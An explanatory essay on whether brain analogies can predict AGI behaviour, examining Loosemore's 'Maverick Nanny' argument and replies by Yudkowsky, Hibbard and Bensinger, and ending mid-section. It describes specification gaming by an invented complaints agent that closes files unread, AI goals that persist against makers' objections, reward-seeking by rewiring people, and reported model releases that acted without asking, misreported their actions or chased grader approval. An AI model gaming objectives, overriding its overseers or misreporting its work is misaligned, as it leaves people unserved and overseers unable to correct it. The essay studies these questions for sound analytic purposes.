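# Whether brain analogies can forecast how artificial general intelligence will behave

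## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies and governments would like to know how such a system will behave before they rely on it. Many forecasts start from human intelligence, the only example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. A brain analogy is an argument that an AI system will behave in some way because it resembles a brain and brains behave that way. Other forecasters start from ordinary software, which carries out its code whether or not the result makes sense. The two starting points give opposite answers to some practical questions.

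### A backlog of complaints

In an invented example, a company connects an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multistep tasks with software tools) to its customer-service records, which hold 4,000 unanswered complaints. The company tells the agent to clear the backlog. A few minutes later, the agent has marked all 4,000 as closed without opening any of them. The operators find out the next morning and write to the agent that customers are still waiting for answers and that closing the files was not the goal.

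A forecaster who reasons from brains expects the agent to treat the message as evidence of a mistake. A new employee who had done the same thing would realize that "clear" had meant "deal with", reopen the files and start reading. People can do this because they check an instruction against everything else they know, including why companies collect complaints. If AGI thinks roughly as brains do, it should be able to do the same. Richard Loosemore made a similar argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), claiming that an AGI heading for disaster would most likely detect the faulty logic itself.

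By contrast, a forecaster who reasons from conventional software expects the agent to do nothing more, because the backlog is empty. If the operators reopen the files by hand, this forecaster expects the agent to close them again, and to close the operators' objection too if it arrives in the complaints inbox.

The mass closing does not favour either forecaster. It is a case of specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task's stated measure without doing what its designers intended, and a bored clerk with a bonus for every closed file might have done the same. The forecasts differ on the reaction to the objection because each forecaster has picked a different reference class, the set of past cases from which one generalises to a new case. One has picked brains and the other programs.

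### From programs to language models

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In conventional software, people write the instructions that determine what the program does. For example, a programmer could write a complaints tool with a single rule that sets the status of every file in the backlog to closed. Anyone who can read the rule can predict what the tool will do. An angry message won't change the result, because no line of the code refers to angry messages.

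A neural network is a program too, though its programmers write much less of what matters. It consists of many simple connected units, and training sets the strengths of the connections. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each unit's output then serves as an input to other units. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody picks them by hand. With ordinary hand-written code, the programmer knows exactly what is going on. The contrast goes back at least to Alan Turing, who planned a learning machine whose inner workings would be, according to the Wolfram Institute's *Human Language and Machine Language*, too incoherent to be worth trying to understand.

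Training is the procedure that finds the weights. The computer runs the network on some examples, scores the results, shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have raised the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The objective is the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. With J for the objective and η for a small step size, the basic rule for each weight is

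w ← w + η × ∂J/∂w

where ∂J/∂w measures how fast J would rise if w rose slightly.

This rule does not place J inside the network. Training produces a set of weights that scored well, and the goal the system ends up pursuing may differ from the objective. An agent whose trainers scored it on the number of files it closed might come to aim at closing files, or at getting the approval of whoever checks the count, since the two went together during training.

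Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they score well on a reward signal. Suppose the complaints agent practises on copies of the company's records, and its trainers give it one point for each closed file. In one practice run it reads and answers 12 complaints and earns 12 points. In another it closes all 4,000 files unread and earns 4,000 points. Training then shifts the weights towards closing files unread. If the trainers had instead given a point for each customer who later confirmed the problem was solved, the unread closures would have earned almost nothing and the weights would have shifted the other way. The network and the learning rule are the same in both versions, so a forecaster who knew only those two things could not tell which habit the agent would pick up.

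A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then trained further to be useful. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out to the journalist George Musser that predicting the next word takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. The second stage often includes reinforcement learning. When an LLM runs the complaints agent, it receives the instruction to clear the backlog as text, along with the rest of its input, and it sends commands to the records system as text, without anyone having written code that tells it to close files.

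### Resemblance, process, flexibility, rigidity

Two systems have a functional resemblance when their parts do similar things, whatever those parts are made of. An employee's brain cells let them check the phrase "clear the backlog" against what complaints are for. If some part of the agent does the same job with arithmetic, the two are functionally alike in that respect, but calling the agent's network "neural" does not show that it has such a part.

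Changing weights do not show flexibility either. Brains and networks both change as they learn. But in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that plasticity in a brain just means that the brain's algorithm has variables that can change. Practically every algorithm has those, including the counter for a player's health in a video game.

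Process-level behaviour is how a system reaches and revises its conclusions and plans, as distinct from the goal it pursues. For the complaints agent, it covers whether the agent considered more than one reading of "clear", whether it looked inside any file, and how the operators' message affected its plan. Whether the agent is pursuing an empty list or satisfied customers is a separate matter. An agent pursuing an empty list could still revise its plan cleverly after the operators' objection, for example by sending each customer a polite apology before closing the file so that nobody complains the next morning.

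Flexibility means weighing context, noticing one's own errors and changing course when needed. A flexible agent treats the literal wording of its instruction as a soft constraint, a condition that counts for or against an answer and can be outweighed by others. An agent told to "clear the backlog" has a reason to close files, but it has a stronger reason not to if nobody has read them.

Algorithmic rigidity means carrying out a fixed rule or objective literally, whatever the context. The rigid agent closes the files, and closes them again when they come back. It can still be intelligent, and may find an ingenious way around the lock that the operators put on the "close" button.

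One observation will rarely tell a flexible agent from a rigid one. Suppose the agent reopens the files after an operator complains. It may have understood the objection, or it may be following a fixed rule to undo its last action whenever an operator complains. An agent following that rule would also reopen files it had closed correctly if an operator complained by mistake. To tell the two apart, an observer has to vary the circumstances and check whether the behaviour changes sensibly in response.

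### Behaviour and arrival dates

Most public argument about AGI concerns when it will arrive. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he named 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Byrnes expects brain-like superintelligent AI in 5 to 25 years, but says it might take more or less time.

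None of these figures is direct evidence of how AGI will handle the complaints. Whether someone expects AGI in 2028 or 2050, they can believe that it will close every file unread or that it will apologise, so a forecast of its behaviour needs separate evidence.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive affect forecasts of how it will behave. If AGI comes within a couple of years, it will probably descend from the systems that companies sell today, because there is little time to develop anything else. If it takes longer, it may have a different design, and a forecast of behaviour that fits one design may not fit the next. People have used comparisons with the brain to predict dates as well as behaviour, and the method can be checked against the predicted dates as they pass.

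### What exists in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models between 9 and 18 November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, three Gemini 4 models and GPT-6.2 Astra among them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of slightly earlier models show what kind of systems these are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls it a large language model. Anthropic reports that it trained another recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, first on large datasets to acquire language and then substantially further to make it an effective assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar process, which includes pre-training (the text-prediction stage) and reinforcement learning.

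The leading systems are trained neural networks. People wrote the code that trains and runs them, but no one wrote the logic they use to answer a complaint, so the one-rule complaints tool is a doubtful model for them. They also differ from brains. Language is a distinct faculty in people, and Musser notes that brain damage can take away someone's words but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning in LLMs. People also keep learning from experience, whereas current models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis counts this among the problems still to solve.

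Some researchers expect a later design to close part of that distance. Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that uses the same main learning and decision algorithms as the human brain. He thinks it is so different from LLMs that no one can extrapolate from one to the other. If he is right, we would learn little about brain-like AGI even from a thorough study of how today's agents handle complaints. A brain analogy might then fit brain-like AGI well and LLMs badly, so anyone who offers one has to say which design it is about.

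### Why nobody can settle it by looking

Giving an AGI a backlog of complaints to handle and observing its behavior would settle the argument, but people would first have to agree that a particular system is an AGI.

Many people have announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, the foundation behind a benchmark on which Astra had just set a record, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una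 AGI?* (2026), Brockman has conceded that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined has not come.

"AGI" has several meanings, which is part of the difficulty. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) distinguishes three: a system that does well-specified tasks as a person would, under human supervision; a system that people can leave to work unsupervised; and a system that surpasses everyone. The complaints agent, which closes 4,000 files unread, may still meet the first definition, since a supervisor would catch the error, but it plainly does not meet the second. Anyone who includes reliability without supervision in the definition has therefore answered part of the question about behaviour before observing anything.

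There is no accepted test for artificial general intelligence. The AGI Society lists proposals that range from Turing's imitation game, a test of human-equivalent conversation, to a set of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, where success on eight would count as strong evidence of generality. A system's score on a single benchmark can also depend on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. Most of these tests measure what a system can do, so a pass would not show how the system behaves when its operators say it has done the wrong thing.

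More impressive results have not ended the dispute. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, worked out with Claude. Elon Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still lacked full self-driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV recounts the exchange in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

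Someone who accepts Brockman's claim could treat the Astra models as a first sample, though they fit neither forecast well. Infobae reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because in tests it sometimes went ahead without asking the user and did not always report properly what it had done. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that its successor solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression from the first days after a release, but the behaviour he describes is close to that of the complaints agent, and it gives some reason to doubt that flexibility comes automatically with problem-solving ability.

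There is no agreed AGI to observe, so a forecaster has to examine the analogy itself. The first steps are to write out the argument and say which level of the system is flexible. The next are to examine the resemblance to the brain, direct measurements of flexibility, and the difference between a system's reasoning and its goals. The forecaster then has to examine the software assumption just as closely, and can use the record of past forecasts to help decide how much weight to give the brain analogy.

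## Writing the argument out: Loosemore's flexible AGI and the replies

Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, argues in his 2014 paper against a family of stories in which people build an AGI to do good and it does something monstrous instead. In one, which Gary Marcus told in the *New Yorker* in 2012, programmers tell an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in how the brain handles reward. In another version, by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, the machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore calls this machine the Maverick Nanny.

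The Nanny is the complaints agent with unlimited power, and it carries on when people object. Loosemore thinks the story contradicts itself. The Nanny must be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet believe that kindness might mean forcing on people something they violently oppose. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, so he finds it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent (far more intelligent than any person). In most of the paper, he tries to turn that reaction into an argument.

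### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore traces the stories to an assumption about design. He thinks the people who tell them all picture a "Canonical Logical AI", whose knowledge consists of symbols that stand for things in the world. Logical rules join the symbols into statements, give each statement a degree of truth and derive new statements from old ones. A symbol can't have inner machinery that makes its combinations unpredictable, and what it stands for must be fairly clear. These restrictions cover only the core, so a neural network could still handle vision. A motivation system stores goals as statements in the same format, breaks them into subgoals and scores every possible state of the world.

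The rule that assigns the scores is a utility function, U. Loosemore describes the rest in words, but it is easy to write down. The machine chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, the average score of the states that might follow, weighted by how likely each one is:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

The sum runs over the possible states s, and P(s | a) is the probability the machine assigns to s if it does a.

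Loosemore's alternative is the "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence". Its basic elements need not stand for anything a person could name, and they may have active machinery inside them. They keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many soft constraints as they can (Loosemore writes "weak" constraints). His whole case depends on the system's goals working the same way as its thinking. One badly worded goal statement can't ruin everything, because a large amount of context bears on what the system is trying to do. Loosemore holds that human cognition works like this. He cites James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1986 credited soft constraints with making a system flexible and tolerant of noisy data.

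The leading AI systems of 2026 are not Canonical Logical AIs, because nobody can say what most of their billions of weights represent. That doesn't make them Swarm Relaxation Intelligences. A trained network could interpret a sentence by balancing thousands of clues and still pursue a narrow goal.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

According to Loosemore, anyone who finds the Nanny scenario credible has assumed that the AI follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Such a system cannot consider that its reasoning went wrong, even when it meets evidence that its conclusion is unsound. It may attach a probability of 80% to the conclusion, but once it has reached it, it no longer takes context into account.

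Loosemore then lists things an AGI would know about itself. Many of its abstract symbols have vague meanings, so it might not be sure, for example, that something it identified as an infelicity was one. New information can overturn what it now believes. Its probabilities contain errors, and engineers keep revising its reasoning methods, sometimes with unexpected effects. It also must cut its searches short, so an answer may depend on where it happened to stop. The Nanny therefore knows that it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible, and Loosemore does not believe a coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction.

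In 2015 Loosemore posted a longer version of the argument, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, on the forum LessWrong. It adds that if the Nanny ignores overwhelming evidence about the dopamine drip, it probably ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development, and then it is hard to see how it learned enough to outwit everybody. This is a claim about what learning requires, which experience could support or refute, and it does not depend on showing that the Nanny contradicts itself.

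He also predicts what would happen if somebody started to build a logical AGI. It would notice the contradiction in its own design and look for a better one that took in as much context as possible. It would eventually turn itself into a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence and secure the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions. In the 2015 version, the engineers recruit the unfinished AGI to help redesign itself, long before it has access to any dopamine. He adds that logical designs are probably too inflexible to get even that far.

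### The argument in numbered steps

Loosemore doesn't number his premises. Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the disaster stories, an AGI sticks to a plan although its makers show it that the plan isn't what they meant.
2. An AGI would do that only if its design made it treat its own conclusions as infallible.
3. An AGI clever enough to be dangerous would know that its conclusions are fallible.
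4. No system could combine that knowledge with that design and still be clever enough to be dangerous.
5. So the AGI in the stories cannot exist.
6. People are the only working general intelligences, and they are flexible because they think by satisfying soft constraints.
7. An AGI that works will use soft constraints too, in its goals as well as its thinking, either because its makers chose that design or because a logical AGI rebuilt itself that way.
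8. So AGI will take its makers' objections into account and drop the plan.

The first five steps do not mention brains. When critics accuse Loosemore of anthropomorphism, he insists that he is only holding AGI to ordinary standards of logical consistency. The brain analogy comes in with the sixth step. Someone could reject the charge of incoherence and still think that brains are a good guide to AGI, or the other way round.

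### Zero and seven billion

Loosemore supports the analogy by counting the systems of each design that work at or near the human level. He finds none of the logical kind and about seven billion of the other.

If nobody has ever built a logical AGI, nobody can point to how such machines have behaved and call that behavior inevitable. This objection is fair, but it doesn't show that a logical AGI would behave well, or that nobody could build one.

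The seven billion Swarm Relaxation Intelligences that Loosemore counts are people, and counting them assumes that the 1986 account of human thinking is right and also covers human motivation. In the 2015 version, Loosemore acknowledges that nobody has built a swarm relaxation AGI, so neither that design nor the one he compares it with has a machine example.

Even if his account of the brain is correct, seven billion people are not seven billion separate pieces of evidence about general intelligence. They share a brain design, which they inherited from common ancestors, and nearly all of them grew up among other people who talked to them and corrected them. Once one person has turned out to be flexible, the flexibility of the next is hardly news. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview a thousand pupils from one school in order to learn about schools. A standard correction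 gives the number of independent cases that n related cases are worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely any two cases resemble each other in the trait being studied. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if you can infer one from the other. Seven billion people count as seven billion cases if ρ is 0, as two if it is 0.5, and as about 1.1 if it is 0.9. Nobody has measured ρ for flexibility among general intelligences, and nobody can while there is only one design to sample. But because people share that design, ρ should be close to 1, so Loosemore has roughly one case.

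The human case proves that general intelligence and flexibility can go together, but it doesn't show which human feature is responsible, because all seven billion people have both human brains and human drives. Someone who drops a plan after her colleagues call it appalling may have found a flaw in her reasoning, or she may dislike being hated. An AGI could have her reasoning ability without that dislike. Some people are also inflexible, including fanatics and misers, many of whom understand what others think of them.

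### Smiling faces

Loosemore took part of his argument from an older dispute, which began when Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed giving intelligent machines emotions instead of laws. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected that laws such as Isaac Asimov's rules for robots are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would find loopholes in them. He wanted engineers to build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their reward. Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children.

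Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became MIRI, had raised another objection by May 2003. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine's goal as well as happy people do. The design would appear to work until the AI could make the mannequins. In a draft book chapter in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces that fill the galaxy.

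Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore quotes the objection and finds it quite reasonable. His own complaint about the Nanny has the same form.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky argued on public mailing lists. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that an AI is its code, though people imagine it reviewing the code and handing it back if the code does the wrong thing. He used an often-told story about an army's neural network, meant to spot camouflaged tanks, that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The network looks stupid only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. A network the size of a galaxy, he wrote, would do exactly the same if given the same photographs.

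Six days later, under the same heading, Yudkowsky distinguished the ability to tell two things apart, which any computer can do if the pictures differ, from the ability to sort them into the groups that somebody had in mind. Hibbard had conflated the two. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trains on 15 labelled items, with three human smiles marked "plus" and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". It later meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. A rule that counts only the human smiles as "plus" and a rule that counts all five both fit the training labels perfectly. Neither the new items nor more computing power can determine which rule to use. The choice has to come from information that somebody put into the AI beforehand.

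Hibbard replied with a brain analogy. Human brains, he believed, are reinforcement learners, and people agree closely about what counts as a human being, so a superintelligent reinforcement learner should sort things much as people do. But he said the AI would learn the human consensus if its training rewarded it for agreeing with humans. That condition concedes a lot, because the designers have to choose the goal even if intelligence may help the AI reach it. Yudkowsky had also already suggested how that reward could go wrong. An AI rewarded for human agreement might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

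In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake. He wrote that his AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley faces and called that argument moot. But the machine he now expected from his own design resembles the Nanny, because it recognises human satisfaction well enough and uses that ability to produce satisfaction with less effort. Loosemore's 2014 paper quotes Hibbard's 2006 objection without mentioning this later admission.

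### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The main reply, Rob Bensinger's post *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), came out before Loosemore's paper and answered an earlier essay in which Loosemore made much the same case. Bensinger imagines someone who wishes for his values to be fulfilled and finds himself in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that the genie is superintelligent, so it can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to obey, and that nobody made it cruel. He concludes that the disaster can't have happened, overlooking the possibility that the genie understood the wish but was pursuing something else.

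Bensinger argues that a superintelligence might understand what people mean better than they do themselves. But its utility function determines how it acts on that understanding, and its programmers wrote that function earlier, when the machine was too simple to help them. They could instruct it to adopt better values once it is intelligent enough to know what those are, but they would have to define "better" in the code, and they could get that definition wrong too.

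An invented example using expected utility makes the point easier to see. In it, U scores a future from 0 to 100 only by how much pleasure people feel. The Nanny gives the drip a 95% chance of succeeding, with a score of 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected utility is 95. Ordinary help for the poor and sick has an expected utility of 60. When the programmers protest, the Nanny treats this as evidence that people will resist and lowers the drip's chance of success to 70%. The drip's expected utility is now 70, so the Nanny still chooses it. If the protests had lowered the chance below 60%, the Nanny would have dropped the drip or thought of a less noticeable way to install it.

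This Nanny treats its conclusions as fallible. When its makers object, it revises its probabilities and might change its plan. But their objection can affect only P, because nothing in the design allows it to affect U. So the second of Loosemore's numbered steps is false, because an AGI can persist with a plan its makers hate without believing that its reasoning is infallible, even while correctly believing that they regret the goal they gave it.

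Some of Bensinger's supporting points are out of date. In 2013 he thought that programming an AI to understand an instruction such as "Be friendly" might be at least as hard as programming friendliness directly. Large language models have since learned to interpret such sentences from training on text, without anyone writing rules for their meaning. This doesn't affect his main point, which is about what the system does with its understanding.

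Several commenters under Loosemore's 2015 essay arrived at the same distinction. One imagined programmers who try to write down benevolence and produce a flawed definition, B001, when they want B002. The commenter wrote that the AI may work out that they would prefer B002, but asked why a machine that maximises B001 would switch. Another proposed "value infallibility or goal infallibility" as a better name for the doctrine, since the AI could be quite humble about its logic. A third distinguished doing something dumb because you think it is correct from seeing that it is dumb and doing it anyway.

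Another commenter argued that people can infer what evolution selected for and will happily subvert it to get what they want, for example by using contraception. Loosemore's seven billion cases are therefore also cases of minds that understand the process that shaped them but pursue their own goals instead.

Loosemore's wording on this point changed between the 2014 and 2015 versions of his essay. In both, the programmers tell the Nanny that the drip must be a design error. In 2014, he says the disaster stories make sense only if the Nanny replies "I don't care". That reply includes no claim to be infallible, and Bensinger's genie would say the same. In 2015, the Nanny adds that it doesn't care because its conclusions are correct. That reason creates the contradiction Loosemore wants to find, but his opponents' argument never depended on it.

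### What Loosemore answered

Loosemore replied to the commenter who wrote about B001 and B002 that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense. He said the essay was about the gap between that sense and the one in the machine's code, so declaring the machine right by its own definition begs the question. He has a point about the wording, since Muehlhauser had described his machine as having "motivations of benevolence", which invites the confusion. But his reply does not explain why the machine would give up B001.

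Other readers accused Loosemore of redefining "superintelligence" to exclude any machine that does something terrible. He replies that one can deny that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg without redefining "sea slug", because sea slugs don't have the mouths for it. In the same way, he argues, an AI too poor at handling context to see what is wrong with the drip would be too poor at it to take over the world. This answers the case of a machine that misunderstands its makers, but not Bensinger's genie, which has no trouble with context.

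Later in the discussion, Loosemore conceded that certain planning mechanisms would produce the crazy behaviour in the stories. He wasn't worried about them, because he thought a system that behaved so erratically would never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity. After this concession, his argument rests on a prediction that systems which ignore context about their goals will also be bad at everything else, rather than on a charge of logical impossibility. Mowshowitz's first impression of GPT-6.2 Astra was of a brilliant problem-solver that misreads its users. If other people confirm this impression, it counts somewhat against the prediction, although the model is not a superintelligence.

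He also defended soft constraints as a safeguard. A commenter suggested that an AGI might weigh its constraints badly and decide to sterilise everyone. Loosemore answered that thousands of constraints would all have to fail at once, independently of each other. The commenter replied that they need not fail, because other constraints could outweigh them, as happens in people who sincerely favour human extinction. The failures also may not be independent, a weakness this argument shares with Loosemore's count of seven billion people. If one training process taught the system all its constraints, a flaw in that process could distort thousands of them in the same way, and a thousand constraints might protect people little better than a few would.

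### Goals fixed in detail or left open

Much of this comes from a disagreement about what a goal is. In one view, the programmers write a goal in full detail, and the AGI's later discoveries affect only how it pursues it. In the other, the goal is a rough description such as "make people happy", and the AGI is supposed to find out what that involves, partly by asking. If people then object to the drip, the AGI learns something about the goal itself.

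A small change to the example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the Nanny's goal is to do what its makers meant by "happy", and it is unsure what they meant. It gives 80% to "feeling pleasure" and 20% to "living a life they would choose". The drip scores 100 on the first reading and 0 on the second, and ordinary help scores 60 and 80. At first the drip wins:

drip: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

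help: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64

The protests are strong evidence about what the makers meant, and the Nanny now gives only 5% to the pleasure reading:

drip: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5

help: 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 80 = 79

The machine abandons the dopamine drip plan, though it still maximises expected utility and has no brain-like parts. A logical design can therefore be flexible about its instructions if someone builds it that way, which weakens the link Loosemore draws between flexibility and soft constraints.

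Loosemore's opponents had considered such designs. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky protests that he never wanted programmers to write their own values into a friendly AI, and describes setting its values as "an extremely meta operation". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, predict trouble from an AI with a utility function over states of affairs, but they say openly that they have this architecture in mind. Yudkowsky even thought it an extremely good idea to include code that checks with the programmers. He worried that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains.

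Loosemore asks why a machine that must check its plans with its programmers would rewire them without first asking permission. He says Yudkowsky has tacitly ranked efficiency above every other consideration, and that designers could easily rank it lower. This is a good answer if checking is a rule the machine must obey before it acts, but a poor one if the machine tries to increase the programmers' approval, because rewiring them would be a way to get more of it. Even a system whose goal is open to correction has a fixed part, which is the process that decides what counts as a correction.

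One part of a system can correct another without any mysterious mechanism. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train the model further on the results. So Loosemore was right that designers can use an AI's understanding of language to shape what it does. But they have to set this up, as his opponents had said.

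Loosemore's prediction that a logical AGI would redesign itself is weaker. An AGI that maximises pleasure would judge a proposed redesign by how much pleasure it leads to. If the new design would make it abandon the drip, that counts against the design. The AGI might repair its reasoning, since better reasoning helps with almost any goal, and leave the goal unchanged. Loosemore says it would make the change to avoid instability, but a fixed goal combined with fallible reasoning isn't obviously unstable, as the Nanny with its revised probabilities shows.

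### Sorting the analogy

The brain analogy doesn't depend on the charge of incoherence, so it has to be tested separately. A useful starting point is *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), in which the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of two things being compared into three groups. When physicists compare gas molecules to billiard balls, the positive analogy consists of the features the two are known to share, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as colour, which billiard balls have and molecules don't. The neutral analogy consists of the features not yet known to be shared or different, and physicists can use the comparison to make predictions about these.

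For AGI, the sorting depends on the design, and this example uses a large language model (LLM). Brains and LLMs both consist of many connected units and learn by changing the strengths of connections, and in both it is usually hard to say what a single unit stands for. These features belong to the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes people's lifelong learning, which current models lack, and their upbringing, since no LLM has been a child among other people. Whether the system notices its own mistakes and whether an objection can change its goals start out in the neutral group. Loosemore's forecast is a claim about that neutral group, and adding features to the positive analogy does not confirm it.

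In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha requires a clear connection, in the familiar case (the source of the analogy), between the shared features and the predicted one. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no difference that would break it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in mice by blocking an enzyme. If people have the enzyme too, it is reasonable to expect the drug to work in them. Irrelevant features, such as the two ears that both species have or the tails that only mice have, don't affect the argument. But if the enzyme did something else in people, the argument would fail.

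Loosemore offers such a link for thinking. Soft constraints let many pieces of context shape one interpretation, which plausibly explains why people understand "clear the backlog" as they do. If an AGI uses the same mechanism to interpret instructions, we can reasonably expect it to understand them flexibly.

He offers much less support for his claim about goals, saying only that one would expect the motivation system to use the same mechanism as the thinking. He doesn't show that human motives work that way, or that people listen to objections because of it. Even if they do, an AGI might differ, because evolution and upbringing gave people their motives, while an AGI may get its goals from whatever its training happened to reward. His prediction about self-redesign has no familiar case to support it, since no one has watched a logical mind rebuild itself as a brain-like one.

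Anyone who wants to rescue the forecast of a flexible AGI from these objections needs evidence for the following claims:

1. Soft constraints are what make people flexible, rather than some other feature of brains or upbringing.
2. The AGI will use soft constraints at the level where it interprets instructions and forms plans.
3. The parts of the AGI that do this work resemble the corresponding parts of a brain in function, and the differences between the two don't interfere.
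4. Systems of this kind do notice their own errors and change course sensibly when testers vary the circumstances.
5. An objection can change what the AGI is trying to achieve, as well as how it goes about it.
6. A system that ignores context about its goals can't become highly capable at other things.
7. Developers won't give AGI a goal that nothing it learns can revise, and training won't produce one by accident.

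## Saying at which level a system is flexible and at which it is rigid

A system can execute its instructions rigidly and still handle complaints flexibly. A forecaster who reasons from software therefore can't answer Loosemore by arguing that AGI will be rigid because it will be a program and programs only follow rules. Today's leading systems are programs, and the processors they run on do follow fixed instructions. But "rules" can also mean the policies an agent follows when it handles complaints, and those don't have to be rigid.

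### Turing's traffic lights

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) addresses the same confusion in an argument that humans are not machines, which he calls the argument from informality of behaviour. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could show both at once. She may decide that it is safest to stop, and that decision may cause another difficulty later. Turing agrees that nobody could write rules of this sort for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

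In Turing's reconstruction, his opponents argued that a man with a complete set of rules for his life would be no better than a machine, but no man has such rules, so men are not machines. This is a logical mistake, like arguing that a cat is not a mammal because all dogs are mammals and a cat is not a dog.

Turing suspected that people missed the mistake because they confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be conscious of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If people had no complete laws of behaviour, they wouldn't be machines. But we can only find such laws by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched enough and there were none.

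The forecaster who reasons from software makes the opposite mistake. The processor's instructions and the network's weights together give the complaints agent complete laws of behaviour, but that doesn't mean it has a rule of conduct such as "when told to clear a backlog, close every file". In the one-rule complaints tool, a single line of code is both the law and the rule, which may be why people used to ordinary software so easily make this mistake.

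A system with fixed rules can still be unpredictable from outside. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. The program was completely rigid despite being unpredictable, so surprising behaviour doesn't show that a system is flexible.

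Turing also resolved the apparent paradox of a machine that has fixed rules and can still learn, by distinguishing two kinds of rules. The rules of operation describe how the machine will react whatever happens to it, and they never change. Learning changes other rules, which are more limited and hold only for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws. Neural networks fit the comparison well because the rule for adjusting the weights stays the same throughout training, while the weights change at every step.

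### Stupid ants and a clever colony

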